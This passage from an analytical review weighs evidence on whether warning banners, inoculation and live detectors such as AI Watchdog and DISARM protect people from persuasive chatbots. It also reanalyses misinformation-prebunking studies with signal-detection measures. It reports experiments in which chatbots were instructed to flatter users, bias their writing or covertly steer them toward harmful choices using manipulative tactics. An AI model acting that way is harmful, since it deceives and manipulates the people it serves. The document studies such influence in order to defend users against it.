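Before the trial, the researchers decided to call a banner ineffective only if its interval excluded an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations or more. The table applies that rule. Positive numbers mean that people with the banner were less influenced than people without one.

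| Banner | Less sure of being in the right | More willing to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| AI label | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Warning about flattery | 0.08 (−0.03 to 0.19) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| Warning about flattery and its harm | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Only two of the six intervals stay clearly below 0.15, and one of those is for the AI label. The shorter warning about flattery fails the test on both outcomes. Ibrahim and colleagues fairly write in their summary that warnings did not "reliably" reduce the chatbot's influence. Elsewhere they leave out "reliably", which makes the claim stronger than their own rule justifies.

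Still, any protection was probably modest. The largest improvement within these intervals is 0.20, less than the 0.25 reduction in persuasion from the card disclosing the chatbot's motive in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*.

The trial is also weaker evidence than it seems for a gap between what people think of an AI system and how much it influences them. The longer warning lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 (statistically significant) and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09 (not significant), but these effects are almost the same size. The evidence for a gap is stronger for repairing the conflict, where the longer warning had about zero effect.

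Resistance *R* cannot be calculated here because every participant talked to a flattering chatbot and nobody rated the dispute beforehand. There was presumably some influence to resist, since *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that flattering chatbots made people less willing to repair a conflict than non-flattering ones did.

Judging the banners depends heavily on the size of that influence. Suppose, as an invented example, that flattery makes people 0.40 standard deviations surer that they are right. The shorter warning's improvement of 0.08 would then be an *R* of 0.20, and its interval would extend to almost 0.50. If flattery adds only 0.20, the same improvement would be an *R* of 0.40, and the interval would allow for almost complete protection. A trial of a flattery warning therefore needs a group that talks to a non-flattering chatbot.

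### Other evidence on flattery

People usually need help to see a chatbot's bias. In experiments described in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, participants tended to view flattering chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Correcting that impression may not protect them, because the warnings Ibrahim and colleagues tested made the chatbot seem less objective but did not clearly reduce its influence.

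Marvel and Ju (2026) studied political discussions in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*. Ibrahim and colleagues report that warning labels in the study did not stop flattering AI from making people overconfident about what they know. If the labels contained no refutations, we can infer little about full inoculations from this result, despite the paper's title.

Flattery could also distort the measurement of false confidence. The chatbots in the PsyPost report led people to rate themselves further above average on several desirable traits. If that extends to how people rate their own independence of mind, a flattering chatbot would make them feel more immune to persuasion even without a warning. Researchers could mistake this for an effect of the warning unless they also asked unwarned people the same questions after the same conversation.

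Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning label could create false confidence by making people feel they understand how the system works. They cite research in which a false sense of understanding made people rely more on AI advice, but they did not ask their own participants how easily the chatbot could influence them. Both warnings made people slightly less willing to use the chatbot again (*d* = −0.15 and −0.11), which is some evidence against exposure compensation.

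Using chatbots less would protect people from one that always takes their side, but they could also lose the benefits of ordinary chatbots. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), talking to AI made people's choices more alike on average and improved their accuracy on questions with a correct answer. A more sycophantic AI still made choices more alike, but to a lesser degree. The paper leaves open whether flattery does more harm in politics and in conflicts between groups.

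### Writing suggestions that change the writer's opinion

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, tested a less visible influence. In its first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. One group wrote alone. Another saw suggestions from GPT-3.5, each about 24 words long and in favour of the tests, and could accept them by pressing tab. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without suggestions.

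*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the suggestions moved opinions by almost half a point on a five-point scale. Presenting the same information as a list had a weaker effect, so the information alone can't fully explain the shift. Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggestions.

An example in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* shows why the bias is easy to miss. When someone writing about the death penalty typed "In my view", the AI suggested a common argument, that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. About three-quarters of participants who had AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

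The second experiment tested two remedies. The researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people and, weeks later, asked them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied the biased suggestions. The researchers warned some people about the bias before they started writing and told others immediately afterwards. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that neither "made any dent" in the shift in opinions.

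The second remedy failed even though people who learn that their writing assistant was biased have a chance to correct their opinion before they report it. Participants may not have tried, since most firmly rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced them, or they may have had no way to tell how large a correction to make.

Accounts of the warning's content differ. Mor Naaman, who worked on the study, told Scientific American that the team had told people the AI would be biased. Science News describes the warning as similar to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The wording matters because a statement of motive worked in the British trial, while a general notice about bias had no detectable effect in DiGiuseppe and Robison's. The result of Naaman's study may count against mild disclaimers more than against warnings in general.

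The second experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit. If it had four equal groups, each had about 270 people. A comparison of two groups that size is accurate only to within about 0.17 standard deviations. Measuring opinions in advance would have narrowed that margin somewhat.

### Why these warnings did so little

Part of the reason may be wording. The card in the British trial quoted the chatbot's real instructions, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues' banners said only that the chatbot "may" agree with the user, although it was instructed to agree every time. The banners' phrase "even when you are wrong" also applies only to people who are wrong, and participants were still trying to work out whether they were. Someone who feels in the right can accept the warning as true and still conclude that, in this case, the chatbot agrees for good reason.

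Ibrahim and colleagues add that people may not apply the warning to themselves, because of the third-person effect. A banner could address this by stating, "This chatbot has instructions to take your side, whatever you did." That would make the warning about flattery comparable to the British card, and a trial could then test whether flattery is harder to resist than argument.

Another possibility is that flattery works through feelings that a warning doesn't affect. The banners changed people's considered judgement of the chatbot but left them feeling just as validated. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research on human flattery in which praise continued to influence people's behaviour even after they recognised it as insincere.

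However, one of the experiments in the PsyPost report separated the effects of validation and information. The one-sided selection of facts mainly made people's attitudes more extreme and certain, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. If personal disputes work the same way, what a flattering chatbot leaves out is a greater problem than its validation. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, flattering chatbots were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their perspective.

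A banner doesn't supply the other person's perspective. People who know the chatbot is on their side still have to imagine what the other person would say, and they may not be good at it during an argument. An inoculation could ask them to write two or three sentences from that person's point of view before the chat begins. Ibrahim and colleagues would rather change the chatbot, for example by having it present several perspectives or ask questions before it validates anything.

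Writing suggestions may work differently, because the resulting essay is the user's own. Williams-Ceci mentions three possible mechanisms: people may adjust their opinion to match what they have written, infer their opinion from it, or more easily recall the arguments they have just used. A warning about the AI's bias would do little against any of these once the user has written the essay. The experiments were not designed to distinguish these mechanisms, but the weak effect of the list does suggest that writing matters.

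The shift among people who accepted no suggestions complicates this account but doesn't refute it. A suggestion can influence which points someone covers even if they type every word themselves. Science News reports that Naaman now asks AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts. This seems a sensible precaution, and a trial could easily test it by having half the participants make notes before the suggestions appear.

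These findings don't show that hidden influence is generally more powerful than open argument. The eight weeks of covert persuasion in the trial by Velez and colleagues moved opinion only about a tenth as far as a single session with a biased writing assistant. Persuasion requires people to receive a message and then accept it, and the covert chatbot had trouble with both steps. The writing assistant had no trouble getting its message to people, because every participant had to write about the chosen subject.

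Velez and colleagues add that a company could raise politics more often or argue more forcefully, but either would make the effort easier to detect. The risk of detection may not protect people who are already writing about politics with an AI system's help, since the system doesn't have to raise the subject.

### A watchdog beside the chat

Williams-Ceci wonders whether people need a warning at the moment a biased suggestion appears. Two research teams have built tools that give such warnings in conversations with chatbots. In the *AI Watchdog* trial (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), software checked each chatbot reply, and a cartoon dog beside the chat barked when the software detected a manipulative tactic.

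The 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used ten scripted tactics. These included empty compliments, favouring one brand and claiming human memories. Each tactic came just before a choice, such as which hotel to book. One group had no protection. Two groups read a briefing on the tactics beforehand, and one of these also wrote an example. The other two groups saw alerts from the dog, which named the suspected tactic and asked a question about the reply. One of these groups could dismiss the alert, while the other had to write an answer before continuing.

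| Protection | Choices that followed the chatbot's steer | Tactics that people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Alert that people could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Alert that required a written answer | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the dismissible alert significantly reduced compliance, by 18 percentage points, with a rough interval of 8 to 28. Half of the unprotected group (15 of 30 people) chose a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than the alternative, compared with 13% (4 of 30) of those who saw the alert.

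The alert changed behaviour without improving detection. In every group, at least half the participants flagged nothing. People who saw the dismissible alert rated manipulation as no more present than the unprotected group did (3.12 against 3.51 out of 7, not a significant difference). Ibrahim and colleagues' warnings changed people's opinion of the chatbot without clearly changing its influence, and this alert did the reverse. Measuring only what people noticed would have led researchers to reject the most effective version of the tool.

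Results for the dismissible alert and the plain briefing differed by about 6 percentage points, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance with groups of 30, so it is premature to conclude that alerts work better than briefings. The surprising result that requiring a written answer seemed to weaken the alert could also be due to chance. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing may have competed for the attention people needed to examine the chatbot's message, but they did not measure attention.

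The alerts may also have made people more reluctant to accept suggestions in general. In the dismissible version, about a third of alerts appeared on replies with no scripted tactic, and the compliance figures cover only choices that followed a tactic. If people also rejected more of the chatbot's honest suggestions, part of the benefit came from general caution.

Flattery was among the hardest tactics to spot. People flagged 4% of the scripted compliments and accepted 77% of the suggestions that came with them, the highest acceptance rate for any tactic. But nobody received the same suggestions without the compliments, so people may have accepted the suggestions simply because they were good.

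### Naming the tactic and the hidden aim

The other tool, DISARM, explains more. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a subject such as managing their money. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as high-risk financial decisions. About half of the participants used DISARM, an interface that interrupted after the chatbot's third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, DISARM tagged each manipulative reply. People could open the reply to see the relevant phrase highlighted, along with the name of the tactic, how it might affect them and the hidden aim it might serve.

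Smith and colleagues describe this as inoculation. Unlike a banner, DISARM explains how each tactic works, but it does so during the attack, after the first three replies have already had some effect.

Without DISARM, people moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, and with it they moved 3.3. The resulting *R* of 0.78 is well above the 0.52 for the British motive card. After adjusting for topic, the difference was 12.1 points, with an interval from 7.9 to 16.3. As well as reducing the chatbot's influence, DISARM lowered people's trust in its good intentions from 5.02 to 3.51 out of 7.

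This trial, in which the assistant had a hidden aim, suggests that people can resist covert influence once someone shows them where it is. A general warning that an assistant is biased leaves them to find the bias themselves, whereas DISARM pointed to the biased sentence. The trial can't show which part of the interface produced the effect, because everyone in the treated group had the tags, the explanations and the statement of the hidden aim.

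The result also depends on information no real user would have. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a plan naming the tactic and aim it would use, and DISARM took its tags from that plan. Smith and colleagues also tried software that judged the text alone, but it agreed with human judges barely more often than chance. The two human judges agreed only moderately with each other. AI Watchdog's software worked from the text and matched the script on about 80% of replies, but the researchers had scripted the tactics to fit the same five categories the software looked for.

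Like the notice that Orchinik and Rand tested, DISARM's reminders may have made people reluctant to admit that the chatbot had influenced them, which would make *R* look too high. Regression to the mean may instead have made *R* look too low, because the system offered people the topics on which their initial agreement and confidence were lowest.

People often went along with the conversation even when they could see DISARM's tags. They raised no objection in 40.5% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6%. Those who objected less moved further towards the chatbot's aim (a correlation of 0.28), although people who were harder to persuade may have objected more. A warning may not need to make users argue, since they can discount advice without telling the chatbot.

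### Confidence and staying in the conversation

In DISARM's trial, people rated how confident they were in their belief before and after the conversation, but not how immune they felt to persuasion. Confidence rose by 11.2 points among people without the tool and by 10.7 among people with it. The increases were similar even though one group's beliefs had moved 15 points and the other's 3, so people's confidence would not have shown whether the chatbot had manipulated them.

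Smith and colleagues worry that a tool like theirs could become a "protective honeypot", an interface that alerts people to manipulation while implicitly reassuring them that it is safe to stay. Their trial couldn't detect this form of exposure compensation because every participant had to send at least seven messages.

With an *R* of 0.78, exposure would have to rise to about 4.6 times its usual level to cancel the protection, assuming that each conversation has the same effect. If an inaccurate detector worked from text alone and removed only 30% of the influence, 43% more exposure would be enough. Users might feel just as safe with this detector, since a reply without a tag looks the same whether it is honest or the detector has missed the manipulation.

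## Telling better judgement from general distrust

A warning can reduce a chatbot's influence simply by making people distrust everything it tells them. In a trial where the chatbot always tries to mislead, that distrust looks the same as good judgement, because people lose nothing by rejecting everything it says. But in ordinary use, much of what chatbots tell people about medicines, tax forms or economics is accurate, and people who distrusted all of it would lose that information. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings about political bias did this kind of harm, because warned people kept more of their mistaken beliefs about the economy.

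Research on misinformation has the same problem. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* pools 40 studies with 85,373 participants, but its two main outcomes are how credible people find misleading content and how likely they are to share it. Better judgement would improve both outcomes, but so would general distrust, and adding more participants doesn't help to tell the two explanations apart.

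People already lean towards suspicion when they judge news in experiments. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined 303 results from 194,438 people in 40 countries. Participants could tell true news from false fairly well (*d* = 1.12), but they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true (*d* = 0.32). A treatment that makes people more suspicious adds to the error they already make more often, which is judging true news to be false.

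### Measuring skill and suspicion separately

Signal detection theory grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War, as Stafford explains in *Helping people spot misinformation*. Operators had to decide whether each blip was a plane or static. An operator who reported every blip would never miss a plane but would constantly raise false alarms. Counting the planes each operator spotted would therefore not show who was best at telling planes from static.

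The same reasoning applies to messages from a chatbot. In the invented example below, people judge both manipulative and honest messages before and after a training course. A "hit" means calling a manipulative message manipulative, and a "false alarm" means calling an honest one manipulative.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 60% | 75% |
| False alarms | 30% | 45% |
| Discernment, *d′* | 0.78 | 0.80 |
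| Response bias, *c* | 0.14 | −0.27 |

A test containing only manipulative messages would show detection rising from 60% to 75%, and the course would look like a success. The last two rows show otherwise. They come from these formulas:

*d′* = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, positive for anything higher and negative for anything lower. Before training, z(60%) is 0.253 and z(30%) is −0.524, so

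*d′* = 0.253 − (−0.524) = 0.78

*c* = −½ × (0.253 − 0.524) = 0.14

After training, z(75%) is 0.674 and z(45%) is −0.126, so

*d′* = 0.674 − (−0.126) = 0.80

*c* = −½ × (0.674 − 0.126) = −0.27

A *d′* of 0 would mean that people could not tell the two kinds of message apart at all. The course raised it by only 0.02. Meanwhile *c* fell by 0.41, from a slight leaning towards "honest" to a clearer leaning towards "manipulative". (Studies that ask people to pick out true news, not manipulation, give *c* the opposite sign.)

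Whether such a shift does harm depends on how many of the messages people later see are manipulative. If 10 of the next 100 are manipulative, the course helps people catch 1.5 more of them, on average, but leads them to reject 13.5 more honest ones. If 90 are manipulative, people catch 13.5 more of them and reject 1.5 more honest ones. General suspicion is therefore a reasonable response to a chatbot that a campaign has built to win votes, but a poor response to one that mostly answers questions correctly. A notice on every chatbot needs to improve discernment much more than a notice on a chatbot known to be built for persuasion.

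Subtracting false alarms from hits can make greater suspicion look like greater skill. In the example, the difference is 30 points both before and after the course. But other people might call 19% of manipulative messages and 5% of honest ones manipulative, a difference of 14 points. If they become more suspicious and those rates rise to 60% and 30%, the difference more than doubles, although *d′* hardly changes (0.77 to 0.78). Many studies compare average ratings of true and false items, which has the same weakness.

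Most experiments use rating scales rather than yes-or-no answers. Researchers can treat each point on the scale as a cut-off, work out hits and false alarms at each one, and plot them as a curve. The area under the curve measures discernment. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement, and unlike *d′*, it doesn't assume bell curves.

### The dispute over inoculation games

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, applied this method to five earlier papers that tested *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, a five-minute game about COVID-19 misinformation. Those papers had mostly reported that players became better at spotting misinformation.

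In the reanalysis, discernment rose by 0.17 standard deviations among people who played the inoculation games and by 0.09 among control groups. The difference of 0.08 was far from significant (*p* = .606). Players' tendency to call everything false rose by 0.41 standard deviations more than the control groups' did (*p* = .012).

The title of the reanalysis overstates its evidence. A rough interval for the extra gain in discernment runs from −0.22 to 0.38, so the games may have improved discernment by a worthwhile amount or not at all. The increase in suspicion is better established, though its interval is also wide (about 0.09 to 0.73).

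One of the five papers, by Basol and colleagues, found that playing *Bad News* also raised players' confidence. The researchers had collected ratings of three true tweets but left them out of their article. With those ratings included, the area under the curve rose from 0.73 to 0.75 among *Bad News* players and from 0.70 to 0.71 among *Tetris* players. The *Bad News* players therefore became more confident but showed little sign of better discernment, although a test with only three true tweets is very imprecise.

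Two studies of *Bad News* found better discernment. In the game's first evaluation, with 13,564 players, the area under the curve rose from 0.88 to 0.91. The true items were well-publicised events, which players had little reason to doubt even if they became more suspicious. The researchers had written the false items, so players were less sure about those. A later experiment in India found a much larger gain (*d* = 0.45), but everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another set afterwards, and the second set may have been easier to judge.

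In *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham repeated the Indian experiment with 150 people and swapped the order of the two headline sets for half of them. Discernment did not improve (*d* = 0.04), although the sample was very probably large enough to detect a gain the size of the original one. Nor did it improve among people who saw the headlines in the original order, so easier headlines are not an obvious explanation for the first result. The difference between the two experiments' results remains unexplained.

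Graham and colleagues also found more response bias but no gain in discernment in their four repetitions. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham suggest two ways a game could have this effect. Players may demand more evidence before they call anything true, or they may learn to recognise the tactics correctly and then find them in honest news, since reputable newspapers also use emotional language and divisive framing. The second possibility is a particular concern for lessons about chatbots, because an honest chatbot may also compliment its user or, when the evidence favours one side, list a dozen statistics that support it.

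Many of these experiments also showed participants far more false items than true ones, which can itself increase suspicion. This imbalance can't be the whole explanation, because the *Go Viral!* study used equal numbers of each and still found more suspicion.

### Adding feedback to the game

Several researchers behind the original games responded by adding feedback to the treatment. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) had 191 people play *Bad News* and then rate 12 posts. A random half learned after each rating whether they had been right and which tactic, if any, the post used. A week later, everyone rated the posts they had seen before the game.

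People who also received feedback rated misinformation as less reliable (by 0.56 standard deviations) and real news as more reliable (by 1.03) than people who only played. Suspicion alone can't explain this pattern, because it would lower both ratings. The feedback rewarded extreme ratings, which may have exaggerated the result, but in a second experiment, just telling people whether they were right or wrong also helped.

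Both experiments also asked people how confident they were that they could identify fake news. Feedback made people better judges but had no detectable effect on how capable they felt, which is the opposite of false confidence. This may be because feedback shows people their mistakes as well as their successes.

Four further experiments tested feedback inside the live versions of the games. Without feedback, both *Bad News* and a similar game, *Harmony Square*, lowered trust in real news. For the largest experiment, with 2,558 players, Seabrooke and colleagues report signal-detection results in which feedback cut the rise in suspicion from 0.35 standard deviations to 0.16. Discernment rose by 0.06 with feedback and fell by 0.05 without it.

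The researchers call the gain in discernment negligible, which is fair for the live game. But in that experiment they switched feedback on in some weeks and off in others instead of randomly assigning players to it. The randomised experiments are better evidence, and their results were more encouraging. Halving the rise in suspicion is also a benefit, even if discernment doesn't improve.

### Pooled analyses that disagree

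Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, then reanalysed 33 inoculation experiments with 37,025 participants. Games and videos both improved discernment without making people more suspicious in general. This is the largest signal-detection analysis of inoculation, and it contradicts the 2023 reanalysis on both points.

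Stafford finds the result persuasive, with the reservation that all 33 experiments came from the proponents' extended research group. If the false items in those experiments shared clear but unrealistic signs of being false, people could learn to spot those signs without getting better at judging ordinary news. More experiments with the same kind of item would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove this flaw.

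Another pooled analysis reached the opposite conclusion. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint covering 30 experiments and 30,530 people, found that inoculation and media-literacy training made people stricter but not more discerning. Paying people for correct answers did improve their discernment without making them stricter. This suggests some errors come from lack of effort, and a lesson about tactics may do little to change that.

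This analysis provides weaker evidence on inoculation than its total sample size suggests, because its main comparison included only 729 inoculated people, compared with 5,015 who had media-literacy training. The researchers also had to convert rating scales into yes-or-no answers, and where a scale had a midpoint, they treated midpoint answers as missing and excluded the people who gave them. Overall, they lost 27.68% of participants. People who choose the midpoint are often unsure, and a lesson might affect them most.

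Inoculation probably improves people's judgement of the kind of material its designers use, but the effect is uneven. In *Tune in to the prebunking network!*, Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) tested six videos on a total of 3,186 people. Each video taught one tactic or fallacy, such as fake experts or misrepresenting an opponent's argument. All six helped people detect manipulative posts, so all would have looked successful if the researchers had measured only detection. But only two clearly improved people's ability to tell manipulative posts from honest ones. The video about moving the goalposts in an argument seemed to increase distrust of all the relevant posts.

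### Recognising a tactic without judging the truth

Even if inoculation really improves discernment, it may improve the wrong skill. People can learn to recognise emotional manipulation perfectly and still not know whether a claim is true, because tone is not a reliable guide to truth.

Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024), in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, tested this in five studies with 7,286 people. They took true and false claims from real news and wrote headlines with and without emotional manipulation, so that tone did not indicate whether a headline was true. An inoculation video about emotional manipulation helped people identify it, as in earlier research, but did not help them tell true headlines from false ones.

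The video did improve truth judgements when the researchers combined it with an accuracy prompt, a message that draws attention to whether content is accurate. Judgements improved because people believed true headlines more. The prompt may have worked by reminding people to get the answer right rather than catch someone out, but the studies don't establish this.

For a chatbot notice, the equivalent would be a sentence such as "Some of what it tells you may be correct, so check the claims that matter to you." This would be easy to add, but none of the trials of persuasive chatbots compared notices with and without such a sentence. It might help less in conversations than with headlines, because a reminder to care about accuracy doesn't show people which of an AI's many claims are false.

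### Media literacy and general warnings

The best-known trials of media literacy gave mixed results. Guess and colleagues (2020) showed people in the United States and India a short list of tips for spotting false news, modelled on a Facebook campaign. In the American sample and an educated online sample in India, the tips lowered belief in both false and mainstream headlines, but more for the false ones. In a mostly rural Indian sample, they had no detectable effect. Guess and colleagues counted the larger drop for false headlines as better discernment. It may well be, but they compared average ratings, and the gap between two averages can widen because people have become more suspicious, even if they are no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

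Longer teaching did not solve the problem in a field experiment that Sumitra Badrinathan ran in India during the 2019 election. Participants received an hour of in-person training, which included how to trace an image's source and use a fact-checking website. On average, they became no better at identifying misinformation, and supporters of the ruling party became worse at identifying false stories that suited their politics. People can apparently apply a lesson selectively, which is a risk for any inoculation on a political subject.

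Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, included both trials in a signal-detection reanalysis that was still under way. They concluded that it was not yet clear whether treatments aimed at individuals make people more discerning or only more sceptical.

In experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, Hoes and colleagues (2024) found that fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage about misinformation all reduced belief in true statements as well as false ones. Stafford counts the study as independent evidence against inoculation. However, these treatments didn't expose people to weakened examples with refutations, so the study is better evidence about tips and general alarm than about inoculation.

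General warnings are the closest parallel to a chatbot notice, and in studies they have made people doubt true content. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite an experiment by Clayton and colleagues (2020), in which a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) warned people about deepfakes, which are realistic videos that AI has fabricated or altered. The warnings did not help people spot altered political videos, and they made people more likely to think real ones were fake.

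These warnings told people that deception existed but not how to recognise it. Someone who knows only that some videos are fake can act on that knowledge only by doubting videos in general. A notice that chatbots may manipulate people has the same problem. A card that describes one chatbot's real instructions has less of this problem, because it gives people a reason to doubt that chatbot rather than all chatbots.

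### From headlines to conversations

Studies of conversations with AI need the same kind of comparison, measuring opinion change instead of labels. Some people would talk to a misleading chatbot and others to one that argues fairly from accurate evidence, and some people in each group would be warned first. Suppose each chatbot shifts unwarned people's opinions by 8 points. If the warning cuts the shift to 4 points for both chatbots, it has produced general distrust. If it cuts the shift to 4 points for the misleading chatbot but only to 7 for the fair one, warned people are telling them apart.

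The trials of warnings against persuasive chatbots lacked this comparison, and the finding that trust in AI barely changed after Orchinik and Rand's notice can't replace it. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested only a truthful chatbot, so their experiment can't show whether the same warnings would have protected people more against a misleading one.

Sagarin and colleagues' lessons on advertising come closest to what an inoculation designer would want, because they gave people a rule for telling legitimate appeals to authority from illegitimate ones. A comparable rule for chatbots is harder to find, because whether a list of facts is one-sided depends on what the chatbot left out, and the user can't see that.

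The studies of headlines and tweets also measured something different from persuasion. Participants rated short items one at a time, and the researchers knew which ones were false or manipulative. An AI persuader may make dozens of claims in one conversation, most of them true, and still mislead by choosing which ones to include. Labelling the whole conversation "honest" or "manipulative" would be partly a matter of opinion, and wrong labels would make *d′* less accurate.

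A correct label does not guarantee resistance either, as the open conversations in the trial by Velez and colleagues showed. No experiment has yet shown that raising someone's *d′* for headlines reduces how much a chatbot can change their opinion.

Response bias may also feed false confidence, which experiments could test. People who become more suspicious will catch more manipulative messages, and they may notice those successes. They will rarely find out that a message they dismissed was honest, so they could mistake their growing suspicion for skill. Leder and colleagues' results suggest that training could counter this by including honest examples and telling people when they have wrongly rejected one.

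## Checking whether protection lasts outside the experiment

Someone who reads a notice about persuasive chatbots in January may not discuss housing policy with one until March. The trials of chatbot warnings measured their effects in the same session, while people still had the warning in mind. A treatment that gives people justified confidence on the first day can still leave them overconfident a month later if their resistance fades faster than their feeling of being protected.

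Treatment A, from the earlier worked example, can illustrate this. On the first day it lowers the actual shift by 4 points and the predicted shift by 2, so people gain more protection than confidence. Suppose the protection then halves every 10 days but the added confidence halves only every 60, perhaps because people forget what a lesson taught sooner than they forget having had one. After *t* days, the two curves are:

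protection = 4 × ½^(*t* ÷ 10)

added confidence = 2 × ½^(*t* ÷ 60)

| Days after treatment | Protection (points) | Added confidence (points) | False confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | None |
| 12 | 1.7 | 1.7 | None |
| 30 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 43 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 60 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 120 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The curves for protection and confidence cross on day 12. Researchers who measured both on the first day, or even a week later, would conclude that the treatment doesn't backfire. False confidence peaks around day 43, then shrinks because little of the added confidence remains. If protection and confidence halved at the same rate, the curves would never cross. The risk therefore depends on both rates, but researchers have mostly measured how fast protection fades.

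### How quickly resistance fades

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) ran five preregistered experiments with 11,759 people, reported in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*. They tested a text about scientific agreement on climate change, the game *Bad News*, and a short video about emotionally manipulative language. The table shows the difference between treated and untreated people in standard deviations.

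| Treatment | What people judged | Same day | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | How many climate scientists agree, after reading a misleading petition | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Game | How reliable misleading posts were | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant |
| Video | Which posts were manipulative and which were neutral | 0.30 | – | 0.23 |

Of these three tests, only the test of the text included a persuasive attack, a petition suggesting that scientists disagree about whether humans cause global warming. The petition lowered untreated people's estimate of scientific agreement from 84% to 80%. People who read the inoculation just before the petition raised their estimate from 85% to 92%. That gives an *R* of about 2.5, well above the value for complete protection, so the text must have persuaded people as well as protecting them. The effect that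 remained a month later may partly be memory of a fact. A general warning about chatbots gives people no such fact to remember, so its effect could fade faster.

The game's effect fell by about two-thirds in nine days. That experiment had only 674 people across all its groups, and the interval at nine days runs from about zero to 0.50, so the protection may have disappeared or mostly remained.

The video kept 78% of its effect after a month, although Maertens and colleagues write elsewhere in the article that video effects lost significance within two weeks. Participants in the month-long experiment had also taken the quiz straight after watching. The researchers count such quizzes as a kind of booster, and people who read a chatbot notice don't take one.

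The loss was generally steepest at the start, as in ordinary forgetting. McGuire had expected protection against new arguments to grow at first. The text experiment doesn't settle whether it does, because the attack was on the same claim the lesson had covered, and nobody was tested between the first day and day 8. But its results don't support planning a long wait between a lesson and an attack.

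### What boosters restored

Scores on a multiple-choice test of how well people remembered the treatment predicted its lasting effect better than how motivated they felt to resist misinformation. This is only limited evidence that remembering the treatment makes its effect last, because attentive people may both remember more and resist better. The randomised booster experiments provide better evidence.

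In the last video experiment, some participants watched a booster video after nine days. At 29 days, the effect was 0.23 standard deviations without a booster, 0.25 after a repeat of the original video, and 0.26 after a video that only warned about the threat of misinformation. It was 0.44 after a video that reviewed how to spot manipulative language without mentioning the threat. Reminders that say only that AI can manipulate people resemble the threat video, so they may do little to prolong protection.

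Better memory can't be the whole reason the review video did best. Repeating the original video improved memory slightly more than the review did (0.33 standard deviations versus 0.27), yet it added almost nothing to the effect.

The result for *Bad News* is more worrying. A second game clearly improved players' memory of the lesson, but the researchers still detected no effect on how players rated misleading posts after 29 days. People who remember a lesson well have reason to feel protected. It is unknown whether these players did, because Maertens and colleagues tracked memory and motivation over time, neither of which measures perceived immunity.

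### Election rumours before and after a vote

Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, tested refutations during a real campaign. In the two weeks before the 2024 American presidential election, 5,432 registered voters read an article or talked with a chatbot, both using text from GPT-4o. The treated group's text refuted rumours about either non-citizens voting or errors such as dead people on the voter rolls. The control group's text covered neutral subjects, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two short published articles that made the false claims and rated their agreement with them from 0 to 10.

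Agreement rose by 0.19 points in the control group and fell by 0.13 in the treated group, a difference of 0.32. One to three weeks later, after the election, 4,385 of these people answered the questions again. The difference was then 0.20 (interval about 0.05 to 0.35), so roughly 60% of the effect remained. The chatbot did not clearly outperform the cheaper article, though only 624 people received the article.

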